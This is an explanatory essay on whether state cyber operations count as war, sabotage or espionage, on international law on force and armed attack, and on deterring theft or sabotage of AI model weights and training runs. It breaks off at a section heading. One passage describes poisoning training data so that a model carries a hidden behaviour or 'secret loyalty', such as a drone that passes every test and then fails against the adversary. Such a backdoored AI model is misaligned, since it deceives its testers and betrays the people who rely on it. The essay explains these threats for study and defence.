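# State cyber operations as war, sabotage or espionage, and what the label means for deterring attacks on AI

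## State cyber operations, AI assets and deterrence

A cyber operation is a state's use of computer code or network access to gain information or cause effects in another party's systems. Some operations are espionage, which aims to secretly obtain information that its holder wants to keep private. Others are sabotage, which weakens or destroys a system or its output, usually while hiding who did it. In wartime, cyber operations also support armies in the field. Scholars, lawyers and governments disagree about which operations count as war. The disagreement matters for deterrence because a threat of retaliation must be believable to prevent an attack, and few attackers will expect a military response to spying.

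Companies that build the most capable AI models are now among the targets. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 specialists in AI and security what most needed doing. At the top of the resulting list stood a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. (Several contributors work for a firm that sells security testing to AI laboratories, as they disclose, though a government's deterrence strategy is not something the firm could sell.)

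### How an operation works

The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, part of a 2009 American study, states that a successful operation needs a vulnerability, access to that vulnerability, and a payload. It illustrates these with a locked file cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick. Access is a way to reach the cabinet, which is a very different problem on the International Space Station than in a Washington office. The payload is what the intruder does once the drawer is open. He may burn or alter the papers, while a spy would copy them and shut the drawer again.

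Gaining access usually takes the most work. Intruders may exploit a software flaw unknown to the defender (a "zero-day"), a tampered component, a misconfigured setting, or an employee they have tricked or blackmailed. They can enter some systems over the internet. To enter a system with no outside connection, they need someone close to it, such as an agent on the staff or a supplier who plants the flaw before delivery.

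Next the intruders have to stay hidden. One common method is "living off the land", which means using tools already present in the victim's network so that the activity looks like ordinary administration. The intruders deploy the payload only after this, and that is when they choose between copying data and causing damage.

Up to that point the two kinds of operation can look the same. According to the National Academies committee, the payload is the only technical difference between them, so a victim who finds an intruder may misjudge the intruder's purpose. Lin, a computer security scholar, notes that operations to extract information are usually clandestine and intervene as little as extraction allows, whereas an attacker who wants to break something often cares much less about secrecy, at least once the breaking starts. But these differences are weak clues, because sabotage also begins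 with spying. The effect of a cyberattack can depend on minute details of how the target is set up, so a saboteur first has to study the target quietly from the inside.

CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, judged with the NSA and the FBI that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, was pre-positioning, meaning that it was gaining and keeping access so as to disrupt equipment later. They inferred this purpose from the group's choice of targets and its pattern of behaviour, which did not fit ordinary intelligence gathering. A victim with less evidence might infer the wrong purpose. The US Department of Defense (2011) had faced the same problem from the intruder's side when Congress asked how it weighed the risk that a foreign government would discover an American intelligence penetration and read it as a hostile act. The department replied that it took the possibility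 into account, and put the rest of its answer in a classified annex.

### What there is to steal or break

An AI developer owns, or rents, several things that a hostile state might want to reach.

| Asset | What it is |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has them can run the model |
| Training data | The text, code, images and other material from which the model learns |
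| Training run | The long computation on many chips that produces the weights |
| Chips | The specialised processors that do the arithmetic |
| Data centres | The buildings that house the chips and the networks that join them |
| Power and cooling | The electricity supply, and the equipment that carries away the chips' heat |

A model's weights are the natural target for theft. They are a very large file, and a copy works as well as the original. Copying removes nothing from the owner's machines, so a theft may leave no obvious sign. A thief with enough chips to run the model gets its abilities without paying for the research, the failed experiments or the training run. Gekker and colleagues put the investment behind the weights of leading models at billions of dollars, and point out that a state could turn abilities developed for civilian customers to military or intelligence use. A developer's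 training methods are also worth stealing, and may stay valuable after a particular set of weights is out of date.

An attacker who wrecks a training run, by contrast, gains only from the rival's loss. The size of that loss depends on what breaks. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so in a simple crash they lose only the work since the last copy. Ruined chips or transformers have to be replaced. The National Academies committee observed that the direct effects of a cyberattack can often be reversed quickly, whereas physical destruction requires rebuilding. It also observed that the computer under attack usually matters less than whatever depends on it. For example, disabling a cheap cooling-pump controller can overheat a hall of expensive processors. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre investments, according to the *International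 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

A slower method is to corrupt the training data (data poisoning), which can make the finished model worse or give it a hidden behaviour. *AI Integrity* (2026) separates model sabotage, which lowers a model's capability, efficiency or reliability, from model subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker's ends. It ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest results to achieve. One of its examples is a military drone that passes every test and then fails to engage any target bearing the adversary's markings. Here the attacker gains something usable, so this is at least one exception to the division between copying for gain and damaging for delay.

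Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy modelled on nuclear deterrence in which states would respond to any rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that sets out the same strategy, argues that states have reason to do this because a rival that loses control of a very capable system endangers everyone, while a rival that keeps control can dominate other states.

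Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similarly bleak result by modeling the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this kind of game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, though both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. Cooperation gave the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium was mutual sabotage. This result holds for a game played once. States deal with each other repeatedly and can punish or reward earlier conduct, so the result is better evidence that they are tempted to sabotage each other than that they will.

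### Deterrence

To deter an attacker is to persuade it that an attack is not worth making. There are two ways of doing so, and the Department of Defense named both in 2011 as the basis of its policy in cyberspace. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, or makes success worth little. Deterrence by punishment threatens costs afterwards. If one ignores the cost of the operation itself, an attack pays when

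$$pG > qC,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the operation succeeds, $G$ is what success is worth to the attacker, $q$ is the chance that the victim retaliates, and $C$ is the harm that retaliation would do. Good locks lower $p$. Backups lower $G$ for a saboteur, though they do nothing against a thief. Threats work on $q$ and $C$. Nobody can fill in real numbers, and governments do not decide like this, but the inequality does show why a frightening punishment may deter no one: if the attacker thinks $q$ is close to zero, the size of $C$ hardly counts.

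$q$ depends on three conditions and falls if any one of them fails. The first is attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation and being able to say so credibly. In 2011 the Department of Defense still presented this largely as a problem of detection, because the internet gave attackers some anonymity. It was funding research into tracing attacks and identifying attackers by their behaviour. It added that forensic work on the victim's machines was only part of the job, and that foreign intelligence and police cooperation also mattered. Fifteen years later, Gekker and colleagues judge that the US government generally identifies the source of major operations but finds it harder to prove the case in public, since an accused state can deny everything and the best evidence may be secret.

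The victim also needs the capability to hurt the attacker in return. A state with an air force and a large economy may already have it, but a threat to retaliate through cyberspace is hard to demonstrate. The National Academies committee noted that some cyber weapons work only once or a few times, and a government that displays one helps the other side fix the vulnerability it exploits. When Congress asked the Department of Defense how it would demonstrate its cyber capabilities, the Department replied that it had them but that specific ones were hard to declassify, so adversaries had to take its word for it.

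Deterrence also depends on the victim's will to retaliate. An attacker may accept that the victim knows who did it and could strike back, but doubt that it would, because retaliation is dangerous and the damage may not seem serious enough to justify it. Whether a government would respond is especially uncertain when the target is an AI company. Gekker and colleagues find no clear American commitment to protect privately owned AI assets or to answer attacks on them, and think that an adversary could reasonably consider the risk acceptable. The label given to an attack affects will more than the other conditions for deterrence, because a government raises expectations about its response by calling the attack an act of war and lowers them by calling it a crime.

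### War, armed attack or vandalism

The National Research Council's *On the Nature of Cybersecurity* (2014) records that some writers use "cyberattack" for any hostile action against a computer, while others use it only for actions meant to deny service or do damage, which excludes copying data. People who ask whether an operation was "war" may also mean any of three different things.

A strategist asks whether a state cyber operation resembles war as states have practised it or belongs with older, quieter forms of hostility. Thomas Rid's well-known answer is that cyber operations are sabotage, espionage or subversion. A lawyer asks which rules apply and what the victim may do in return. "Act of war" is not the lawyer's term, and the Department of Defense described it as common shorthand for an act that may permit self-defence. The department instead used the language of the UN Charter, which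 forbids the "threat or use of force" and, in a separate article, allows self-defence against an "armed attack". The Pentagon's later law of war manual also avoids the phrase "act of war", according to Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual*, and its drafters warned that what people casually call cyber "attacks" are not necessarily armed attacks.

Politicians follow no fixed test when they label a cyber operation. A president who labels one is speaking to voters, allies and the state that carried it out, and is choosing how much to promise. In December 2014, one case received all three kinds of label.

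Sony Pictures had made *The Interview*, a comedy about a CIA plot to kill North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. Sullivan (2016) recounts in *The 2014 Sony Hack and the Role of International Law* that North Korea was the first government to speak of war, denouncing the film as "an act of war" in a June 2014 letter to the UN Secretary-General. On November 24, a skull appeared on Sony employees' screens with a message that the senders had obtained all the company's internal data. The hackers may have been inside the network for more than a year. They released an estimated 38 million files in eight batches, including salaries, medical details, private emails and unreleased films. They also deleted the originals from Sony's computers and installed malware that left most of the network inoperable, so the same intrusion involved both theft and destruction. On December 16 they threatened cinemas, invoking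 September 11, and the next day Sony cancelled the film's release.

The White House called the Sony hack "a serious national security issue" on December 18, and the FBI named North Korea as responsible the next day. North Korea denied it, and some commentators suspected Sony insiders. In a television interview aired on December 21, President Obama said he did not think the hack was an act of war. He called it "an act of cyber vandalism that was very costly, very expensive" and said the United States would respond proportionately. AFP's report in SecurityWeek, *Obama Says Sony Hack Was Not ‘An Act of War’*, interpreted his remarks as an attempt to contain tension with North Korea, which was threatening to strike the White House and the Pentagon if Washington imposed sanctions. Senator John McCain answered the same day that the hack was "more than vandalism" and "a new form of warfare". The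 Fiscal Times' *Obama Downplays Sony Hacking* (2014) lists McCain among those who had called it an act of war outright.

The legal reading matched neither man's. Michael Schmitt, an international lawyer, argued in Just Security's *International Law and Cyber Attacks* that lost data and leaked emails, however costly, fell short of what most experts would consider an armed attack, and that states were highly unlikely to treat them even as a use of force. He thought it defensible to call the operation a breach of American sovereignty if North Korea was behind it. Such a breach would allow the United States to take countermeasures, acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, such as hacking North Korean systems in return. *The Sony Hack*, from the University of Virginia School of Law, agreed, with a reservation in case the hackers had destroyed physical equipment. Sullivan went further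 than either, saying that the hack as a whole was arguably an orchestrated attack on the United States and that lawyers needed new thinking to deal with it.

On Schmitt's reading of the law, Obama's term, "vandalism", understated the operation, since vandalism is ordinarily a police matter and a breach of sovereignty is a wrong between states. McCain's term overstated it, but he called for vigorous action "including reimposing sanctions", which a government can take without being at war. On December 22 North Korea's internet reportedly went down for nine hours, and the State Department refused to comment on whether the United States was involved.

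If the intruders had stolen an AI model's weights and then wiped the cluster that trained it, officials would have had to choose among the same labels, with far more at stake than a film. The first question is whether such operations are war, sabotage, espionage, or some mixture that changes as the intruder moves from copying data to damaging systems. The second is which threats the next attacker will believe once a government has settled on an answer.

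## Whether a cyber operation can be an act of war

In February 2011 Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, warned Congress that the next Pearl Harbor might be a cyber attack. Experts and defence officials had been predicting cyber war for almost two decades. Thomas Rid, who taught war studies at King's College London, replied in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that cyber war had never happened, was not happening, and was unlikely to happen. He expanded the article into a book a year later, and much of the later debate has been a response to his argument.

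1. An act of war is an act of force that is potentially lethal, instrumental and political.
2. No cyber operation on record has had all three features on its own.
3. So no cyber operation on record is an act of war.
4. Politically motivated cyber attacks are all sophisticated versions of sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are as old as warfare.

Subversion means undermining an authority or institution, or turning a system against its owner. Rid takes the three features from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who described war in *On War* as an act of force to compel an enemy to do one's will. An act is potentially lethal if it could kill someone on at least one side. It is instrumental if it uses violence, or the threat of it, to make the enemy give way. It is political if it serves a larger purpose, and Rid adds that the act and its purpose must at some point be attributed to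 one side.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps, but step 4 does not, because an operation could fail the test for war without fitting any of the older categories, or could fit one of them and also be war. The forecast in the title is a separate claim, which assumes that future operations will resemble past ones.

### The early cases

The most violent case in Rid's survey may never have happened. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had let Soviet agents steal doctored control software for a Siberian gas pipeline. By his account, in 1982 the software ran the pumps and valves beyond their limits and caused an explosion of about three kilotons. Rid found no press reports from 1982 to support this, and a retired KGB officer from the region denied it. Reed himself reported no casualties, but an explosion of that size would seem at least potentially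 lethal. If the story were true, the operation would fail Rid's test mainly because the United States hid its part at the time and demanded nothing of Moscow.

Estonia's case is much better documented. In April 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and for about three weeks attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with more requests than the servers could answer (a denial-of-service attack). The prime minister, Andrus Ansip, asked how this differed from blockading a country's harbours. Rid replied that it differed on all three features. Ships enforcing a blockade can sink vessels that try to run it, whereas a flood of web requests cannot hurt anyone. A blockade also has a definite objective, and the navy behind it sails under a flag, while the attack on Estonia looked more like an undirected protest by people who stayed anonymous.

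Gary McGraw, a software security specialist who worried far more than Rid about cyber war, shared Rid's view of the Estonia case. He told an interviewer that the attack was not cyber war because it had little impact and individual criminals had carried it out (The Hacker News, 2010).

The cyberattacks on Georgia in August 2008 are harder to classify because Russian troops were invading at the time. Hackers defaced Georgian government sites and flooded others with traffic, and the central bank suspended its electronic services for several days. Rid thought the main damage was that the government had difficulty getting its message out. Nobody showed that the Russian army had directed the hackers, and the flood of traffic injured no one. Rid did not think the attacks on websites would have amounted to war without the invasion.

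### Why code is violent only indirectly

In *More Attacks, Less Violence*, a short reply to his critics, Rid (2013) gives a more general reason for doubting that computer code could be an instrument of war. He points out that code cannot harm a human body, only a machine that a computer controls. A bomb brings its own explosive, but an attacker who wants to destroy something with code has to use energy already in the target, such as the pressure in a pipe or the momentum of a turbine. Rid calls this destruction "parasitic on a target".

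This seems right, and it explains why the early cases were so mild, since a ministry's website holds no energy that could do harm if released. But it only describes how a cyber operation could cause violence, without ruling violence out. It also implies that the possible harm grows as people connect more heavy machinery to networks.

Rid also concludes that violence by computer code can never become authority. He says that force stops being mere violence and becomes authority when a sovereign uses it to uphold the law, but that violence by code cannot do so because it is indirect. He does not explain why indirectness should prevent this, and the rest of his case does not need the claim.

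Contrary to the alarm about cyber war, Rid concludes that cyber attacks make sabotage, espionage and subversion less violent, as well as easier. Saboteurs once had to get into the factory, and strikers who broke machines sometimes ended up in street fights. A remote saboteur may never go near the site and can often stop a process without breaking anything. Spies can steal files without risking an agent.

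### Must an act of war be able to kill?

In *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013), John Stone objects to the first step of Rid's argument, especially the requirement that an act of war be lethal. Stone argues that Rid treats force, violence and lethality as if each implied the next. Clausewitz's word *Gewalt* can mean either force or violence, but Stone reads it as physical force, the kind that causes physical change. In his account, violence results when someone uses force to hurt, damage or kill, so it can be done to things as well as people and need not be lethal.

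Stone's main example is Schweinfurt, the Bavarian town that made almost all of Germany's ball bearings. American bombers raided it twice in 1943, killing 203 people on the ground the first time and 276 the second. The Allies foresaw the deaths, but their target was the factories. Rid defines sabotage as a deliberate attempt to weaken or destroy an economic or military system, mainly by targeting things, and the raids fit that definition. Stone accepts that they may have been sabotage but argues that they were also acts of war. Western air forces have long preferred destroying an enemy's equipment to killing his people, and Stone thinks it unrealistic to reclassify all such attacks as sabotage rather than war.

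Stone also considers whether typing on a keyboard involves force at all. He compares it to an assassin sliding a stiletto gently between the ribs. The assassin uses very little force, but the design of the blade makes the wound deadly. A few keystrokes can likewise set off a very violent chain of events.

The example of Schweinfurt weakens Rid's definition less than Stone supposes. Rid required only that an act be *potentially* lethal to someone, and the raids killed 479 people on the ground. Stone does succeed against step 4. If the same raid can be both sabotage and war, then showing that a cyber operation is sabotage does not show that it is not war. Rid does not mention Schweinfurt in his reply. He argues that sabotage need not be violent, and quotes a union leader of 1913 who wanted machines disabled for the length of a strike but left undamaged. That is true of some sabotage, but the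 argument does not apply to sabotage that destroys things.

Stone also objects to the requirement that someone eventually be identified as responsible. He says that even if every past act of war had a known author, a state could in future use covert force to pursue a concealed goal, and that Clausewitz's definition does not exclude this. Rid's short reply does not address this point either.

### Grave harm without war

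Lucas Kello, a scholar of international relations at Oxford, concedes more to Rid than Stone does. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters with Lindsay, Kello accepts for the sake of argument that cyber operations had so far caused no deaths or physical destruction equivalent to war. But he objects to the word "merely" in Rid's conclusion that cyber attacks are merely old activities in a new form. Kello had argued in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013) that cyber weapons are widening the range of harm that falls between the concepts of war and peace. He later called this condition "unpeace". The Japan Times (2019) explains the term by saying that no two-way division between war and peace describes what states do online.

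As evidence, he cites a series of cases in which the harm seems to grow: attacks that disrupted banking and government in Estonia, paralysed Georgia's central bank, destroyed hundreds of Iranian centrifuges, and disabled tens of thousands of computers at the world's largest oil company. He also notes that Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause over an attack that Rid classes as far short of war.

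Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who had studied the attack on the Iranian centrifuges, doubted that cyberspace favours the attacker so heavily, because he would then have expected more major attacks. He knew of only one that had damaged physical infrastructure. In his view, states use cyber operations for purposes that long predate the internet, such as spying, blockade, piracy and protest, because cyber operations are a poor means of coercion or conquest. Kello replied that nuclear attacks are rare too. Fear of retaliation may also hold back the worst cyber attacks, he argued, so their absence does not prove that cyber weapons are weak.

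The comparison is limited because everyone knows what nuclear weapons do, since the United States used two of them on cities, whereas nobody has seen a cyber attack on a comparable scale. The absence of a catastrophic cyber attack fits Kello's explanation and Lindsay's about equally well. Kello's argument is stronger on Estonia. An operation that leads a government to consider asking its allies for help matters for security whether or not it meets a definition of war, and "unpeace" at least provides a category for it, though that classification doesn't settle how the government should respond.

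Richard Harknett and Max Smeets similarly argue in *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* (2020) that the dispute over war led scholars to study single incidents and dismiss most of them as a nuisance. A state can link many operations into a campaign, for example by stealing parts of a missile defence design from companies in several countries, and end up stronger relative to its rivals without fighting. They ask why a state would mount a spectacular attack if it can gain as much unnoticed. If they are right, Rid's forecast is more likely to hold, but defenders could still lose as much to campaigns they don't notice.

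### Dependence and inevitability

McGraw accepted a narrow definition of cyber war but disputed the forecast. He argued that cyber war was inevitable because power grids, transport and finance all run on software full of flaws that even weak states or groups can exploit. His remedy was to write better software. Jason Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, raised a similar worry in a debate with Rid at the Brookings Institution, although he agreed that cyber war had not yet happened. He told Breaking Defense (2013) that we would have cyber war "when there's dead people", and that the risk would rise as networks came to control generators, aircraft and cars.

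Rid answered McGraw partly with McGraw's own account of how attacks work. Software attacks exploit insecure software, so by default they disrupt software and the business that depends on it. Another critic, Dale Peterson, had shown that wrecking industrial machinery takes work tailored to the particular plant. This argument about effort was fair in 2013. It gives a reason to expect few such attacks, but it cannot show that there will never be one, and the tailored work can become easier.

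But McGraw's premises do not show that cyber war is "inevitable" either. They show that someone could attack a vulnerable and important system. Whether anyone will depends on what they would gain, which Erik Gartzke addresses in a separate argument.

### What an attacker gains

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Gartzke argues that states fight, or threaten to fight, to coerce an opponent or to take something by force, and that the internet is a poor means of doing either.

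To coerce a victim, a state has to make it believe that refusal will bring unacceptable harm. Cyber threats are hard to make believable because demonstrating the weapon tends to make it less effective. Anonymity protects the attacker from revenge but leaves the victim with nobody to give in to. "How does one surrender to no one in particular?" Gartzke asks. A victim might also receive demands from someone who had nothing to do with the attack.

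An attacker could also do damage without making threats first. But most damage done over a network is temporary, so it changes the balance of power only if the attacker acts before the target recovers, for instance by sending in troops while the radars are down. In an essay for Lawfare, Gartzke argues that the feared "cyber Pearl Harbor" would anger and mobilise the United States but achieve nothing lasting unless an invasion followed. He expects states that already have strong armed forces to benefit most from cyber war, since they can exploit the openings it creates.

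Gartzke's remarks on anonymity support Rid's insistence on attribution better than the historical record does. If war is a way of making an enemy yield, the enemy has to know whom to yield to. But an attacker who wants a particular facility out of action for a year does not need its owner to concede anything, and may do best by never being identified. In such cases Gartzke's argument depends on the damage being quick to repair, and some targets cannot be repaired quickly.

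### Cyber operations during wars

Rid's thesis is that no cyber operation has been an act of war *on its own*. He never denied that armies would use cyber operations in wartime. In *Book Review*, a largely favourable notice of Rid's book, Schneier (2013) stresses that Rid expects cyberspace to play a role in war, but a more limited one than the alarmists claim. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the best test of his thesis so far.

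On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian forces invaded Ukraine, attackers got into the management system of a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote memory in tens of thousands of modems and cut off customers across Europe, including parts of the Ukrainian state and armed forces. A wind turbine maker in Germany lost its remote link to 5,800 turbines, though the turbines kept running. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia in May. How much the attack helped the invaders is disputed. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian official, at first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had relied mainly on other links.

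The Viasat operation was similar in purpose to cutting an enemy's telephone lines on the morning of an attack. It was political and instrumental, and in May several governments attributed it to Russia. It could also have contributed to deaths if a unit had missed a warning, but the direct cause would have been Russian weapons. If the same code had wiped the same modems in peacetime, with no troops on the border, Rid would have called it sabotage, and most people would probably have agreed.

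On 12 December 2023, in the middle of the war, hackers disabled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. It had about 24 million customers, some of whom had no service for days. Ukraine's security service said that the intruders had been inside the network since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers. Air-raid sirens in some places stopped working, so this attack, too, could have cost lives by leaving people without warning of a missile. Unlike the Viasat operation, it was not timed to any obvious offensive. If Gartzke is right, an attack like this will cause great trouble but do little to decide the war, and Kyivstar had largely restored its service within about a week.

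Less is publicly known about cyber operations in the 2026 war in which the United States and Israel attacked Iran. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had acted first, to disrupt Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond, but he did not say how. He was describing his own side's success, so he is not an impartial witness, and outsiders cannot separate the effects of the cyber operations from those of jamming and bombing. If his account is accurate, it is a clear example of what Gartzke had in mind, in which a militarily stronger state uses a cyber operation to gain a brief advantage and then exploits it with an air attack.

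Roche and Blaine (2023), in *The Folly of Cyber War*, take the fighting in Ukraine as evidence that cyber operations have achieved little beyond occasional successes. The cases above are consistent with that, but they are weak evidence about what cyber operations could do in peacetime, because a state that is already firing missiles at power stations has less reason to spend months preparing to shut the stations down with code.

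Ukraine and Iran are therefore consistent with Rid's thesis, but they also show why it is hard to refute. States have most reason to mount a serious cyber attack when they are fighting or about to fight, and an attack made then doesn't count as an act of war on its own. A lawyer or a general would readily call the Viasat operation an act in a war. But a government that finds its systems wrecked in peacetime needs to know whether such an operation could start a war.

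### A blackout that kills patients

Suppose one state secretly uses code to burn out several transformers in a rival's power grid. A hospital's backup generators fail, and six patients on ventilators die. Engineers restore power after two days. Nobody claims responsibility or makes a demand, and no troops move.

| View | Is it an act of war? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Healey | Yes | People have died |
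| Roche and Blaine | Yes | A state has used computers to harm an opponent |
| Stone | Yes, if the state had a political purpose | Force has done violent damage; neither the deaths nor an identified attacker is needed |
| Rid | No, as things stand | It is lethal, but it compels nobody to do anything and has no known author |
| Kello | Probably not; it is unpeace | The harm is grave but well short of a war's destruction |
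| Gartzke | Not in any useful sense | The attacker has no lasting gain without other forces to exploit the damage |

Whether anyone died is the simplest test of whether a cyber operation is an act of war, and probably the worst. In 2024 a criminal gang's ransomware disrupted blood testing for several London hospitals, and one of them later confirmed that the delay had contributed to a patient's death. The gang wanted money, and hardly anyone would call the attack war. Healey was talking about conflict between states, so a test based on his remark would also have to require at least a political purpose. Roche and Blaine define cyber war as a state's use of computers and networks to harm an opponent, which would also include a great deal of minor sabotage and arguably some spying.

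Stone's answer is weaker than it looks, because he relies on a dictionary definition of violence that requires an *intention* to hurt, damage or kill. If the code had only opened some switches, and the attacker had expected the generators to work, the attacker would have broken nothing and would not have meant to hurt the patients. Stone would then have to say either that the attack was not violent or that foreseeable harm is enough to make it violent.

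Under Rid's definition, a cyber operation can become an act of war without causing further damage. Suppose the attacking government announces the next morning that it caused the blackout and will black out another city unless its rival withdraws from a disputed border. The operation is now lethal, instrumental and political, even though no troops have moved and the code killed indirectly, through a transformer and a ventilator. Rid would have to accept that it was an act of war and that his forecast had failed.

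A government that reserved military retaliation for acts of war in Rid's sense would therefore give attackers a reason to keep quiet, since even a lethal attack would not count as an act of war if the attacker stayed silent. Stone's definition removes that incentive, but it would count the burning of the transformers as an act of war even if every patient had lived, and an attacker may well doubt that any government would go to war over transformers.

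## What international law counts as force or armed attack

A lawyer advising the government whose transformers burned would start from the UN Charter rather than the phrase "act of war". Article 2(4) of the Charter bans force, and Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence. Customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, covers lesser wrongs. It forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs and, on most views, to violate each other's sovereignty. The victim's lawful responses depend on which of these rules the attacker broke.

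| Step | What puts an operation there | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| No breach | It is unfriendly but breaks no rule between states | Retorsion |
| Breach of sovereignty | It infringes a state's control over its territory, including the computers there | Retorsion and countermeasures |
| Forbidden intervention | It coerces a state in a matter that the state may decide freely | Retorsion and countermeasures |
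| Use of force | Its effects resemble those of conventional weapons | Retorsion and countermeasures; on the American view, self-defence too |
| Armed attack | It is among the gravest uses of force | All of the above, and force in self-defence, alone or with allies |

Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful response, such as expelling diplomats, so a government can use it even against an operation that broke no rule. Countermeasures, such as hacking back, are lawful only in response to another state's breach of international law. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, collects governments' legal positions. Its *National position of France (2019)* gives the French defence ministry's view of the further conditions. A countermeasure must aim to make the wrongdoer meet its obligations, be proportionate to the injury, and involve no force. The victim must normally give notice, though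 France would skip this in urgent cases. France also holds that only the victim may take countermeasures, not allies acting on its behalf.

All this assumes that the victim has identified the right state. If it has not, the accused state has committed no breach, and the victim's countermeasure is itself unlawful. France maintains that international law does not require a victim to publish its evidence. The African Union, in the text reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, places the burden of substantiating the claim on the accuser.

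A state may also plead necessity, which does not depend on an earlier breach, but it must show a grave and imminent peril. The international lawyer Masahiro Kurosaki (2026) calls the plea narrow and contested in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*.

### The Nicaragua judgment

The distinction between force and armed attack comes largely from a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. In the early 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua also accused it of mining Nicaraguan ports. The United States said it was defending El Salvador, where it believed Nicaragua was supplying rebels.

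In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks, judged by their "scale and effects". A state that sends an armed band across a border commits an armed attack if the same operation by regular troops would have been large and harmful enough to count as one rather than as "a mere frontier incident". Giving rebels weapons or logistical help is not an armed attack, though it may be a use of force or an intervention.

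The court did not specify how many deaths or how much damage would meet the test. It devised the test for attacks by armed men, and lawyers apply it to cyber operations by analogy. France and the African Union both take this approach and would decide case by case whether an operation meets the test.

The judges held that intervention is wrongful when a state uses coercion over choices that must remain free, such as another state's political system or foreign policy. Locking a finance ministry's files until the government drops a tariff would be a clear example. But a saboteur who demands nothing may not be coercing anyone, and silent sabotage falls outside Rid's definition of war for much the same reason. Governments disagree about how much pressure is needed. The African Union defines coercion as a policy designed to restrain another state's will, whether or not it succeeds. France goes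 further and treats interference that may harm its political, economic, social or cultural system as a possible violation, without mentioning coercion. Pentagon lawyers acknowledged in CCDCOE's *National position of the United States of America (2020)* that states do not agree on the scope of the non-intervention principle.

The judgment also limits allies, who may fight for a victim only if it declares that it has suffered an armed attack and asks for help. They have no right to answer a lesser use of force with arms. This matters for NATO, whose members promise in Article 5 of their treaty to treat an "armed attack" on one as an attack on all. The judges expressly left open what the victim of a lesser use of force may do itself.

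### A power station shut down for two days

There are no internationally accepted criteria for deciding when a cyber operation is a use of force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that operations that directly cause death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as a use of force. His examples were a nuclear meltdown, a flood from an opened dam and a plane crash, which are easy to classify because a bomb could cause the same harm.

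Many lawyers turn to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* 2.0 for harder cases. Nineteen international lawyers wrote the manual, which was published in 2017 and is not legally binding. It lists eight factors for judging whether states would treat an operation as force. Most of the factors were developed from earlier work by Michael Schmitt, the lawyer who assessed the Sony hack.

Suppose hackers in a foreign army break into the control network of a gas-fired power station in peacetime and shut the station down. The operators need two days to regain control and restart it, and 300,000 homes have no electricity in the meantime. Nothing breaks and nobody is hurt. The foreign government stays silent, but the victim state's intelligence service traces the operation to the hackers' army unit.

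| Factor | What it asks | The power station |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm did the operation do, above all to people and property? | No injury or physical damage, but two days without an essential service |
| Immediacy | How quickly did the effects appear, leaving how little time to settle matters peacefully? | The power failed at once |
| Directness | How closely did the harm follow from the act? | Closely for the blackout, less so for losses such as spoiled food |
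| Invasiveness | How far did the intruders get into a system that was meant to be secure? | Into the controls of the station |
| Measurability | Can the victim identify and count the consequences? | Yes, in homes and hours |
| Military character | Was it connected with military operations? | An army unit did it, but the target was civilian and there was no fighting |
| State involvement | How close was the state to the operation? | Its own armed forces carried it out |
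| Presumptive legality | Is this a kind of act that the law generally leaves alone, as it does propaganda? | No |

Most of the factors favour calling this a use of force, but a majority doesn't settle the question, because severity matters most. On Schmitt's account, physical harm to people or property is enough by itself and minor inconvenience is never enough. Two days without electricity lies somewhere between them. Some of the other factors would fit espionage just as well, since a spy employed by a foreign army may also get deep into a secure system. The list has no separate factor for how long the effects last, so the quick recovery has to be considered under severity.

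The shutdown could reasonably be called a borderline case that probably falls short of force. The factors predict how governments will react. The Congressional Research Service explains that the closer a state's connection to an operation, the more likely other states are to characterise it as force. This helps an adviser predict whether allies will agree, but it gives no independent standard for judging whether they are right.

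Koh's formula would probably exclude the shutdown because nothing was destroyed. Britain asks whether an operation has the same or similar effects as a physical attack, according to CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2021)*. This test is of limited help because the answer depends on which physical attack is chosen for comparison. A bomb would have left the station in ruins, but a small raiding party could have held the control room for two days and left without breaking anything.

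It would be much easier to argue that the hackers had used force if they had spun a turbine past its limits and wrecked it, or if they had burned transformers and killed six patients, as in the earlier example. It is less certain that the attack in that example was grave enough to be an armed attack, because the court never said how many deaths are required.

### Harm that leaves nothing broken

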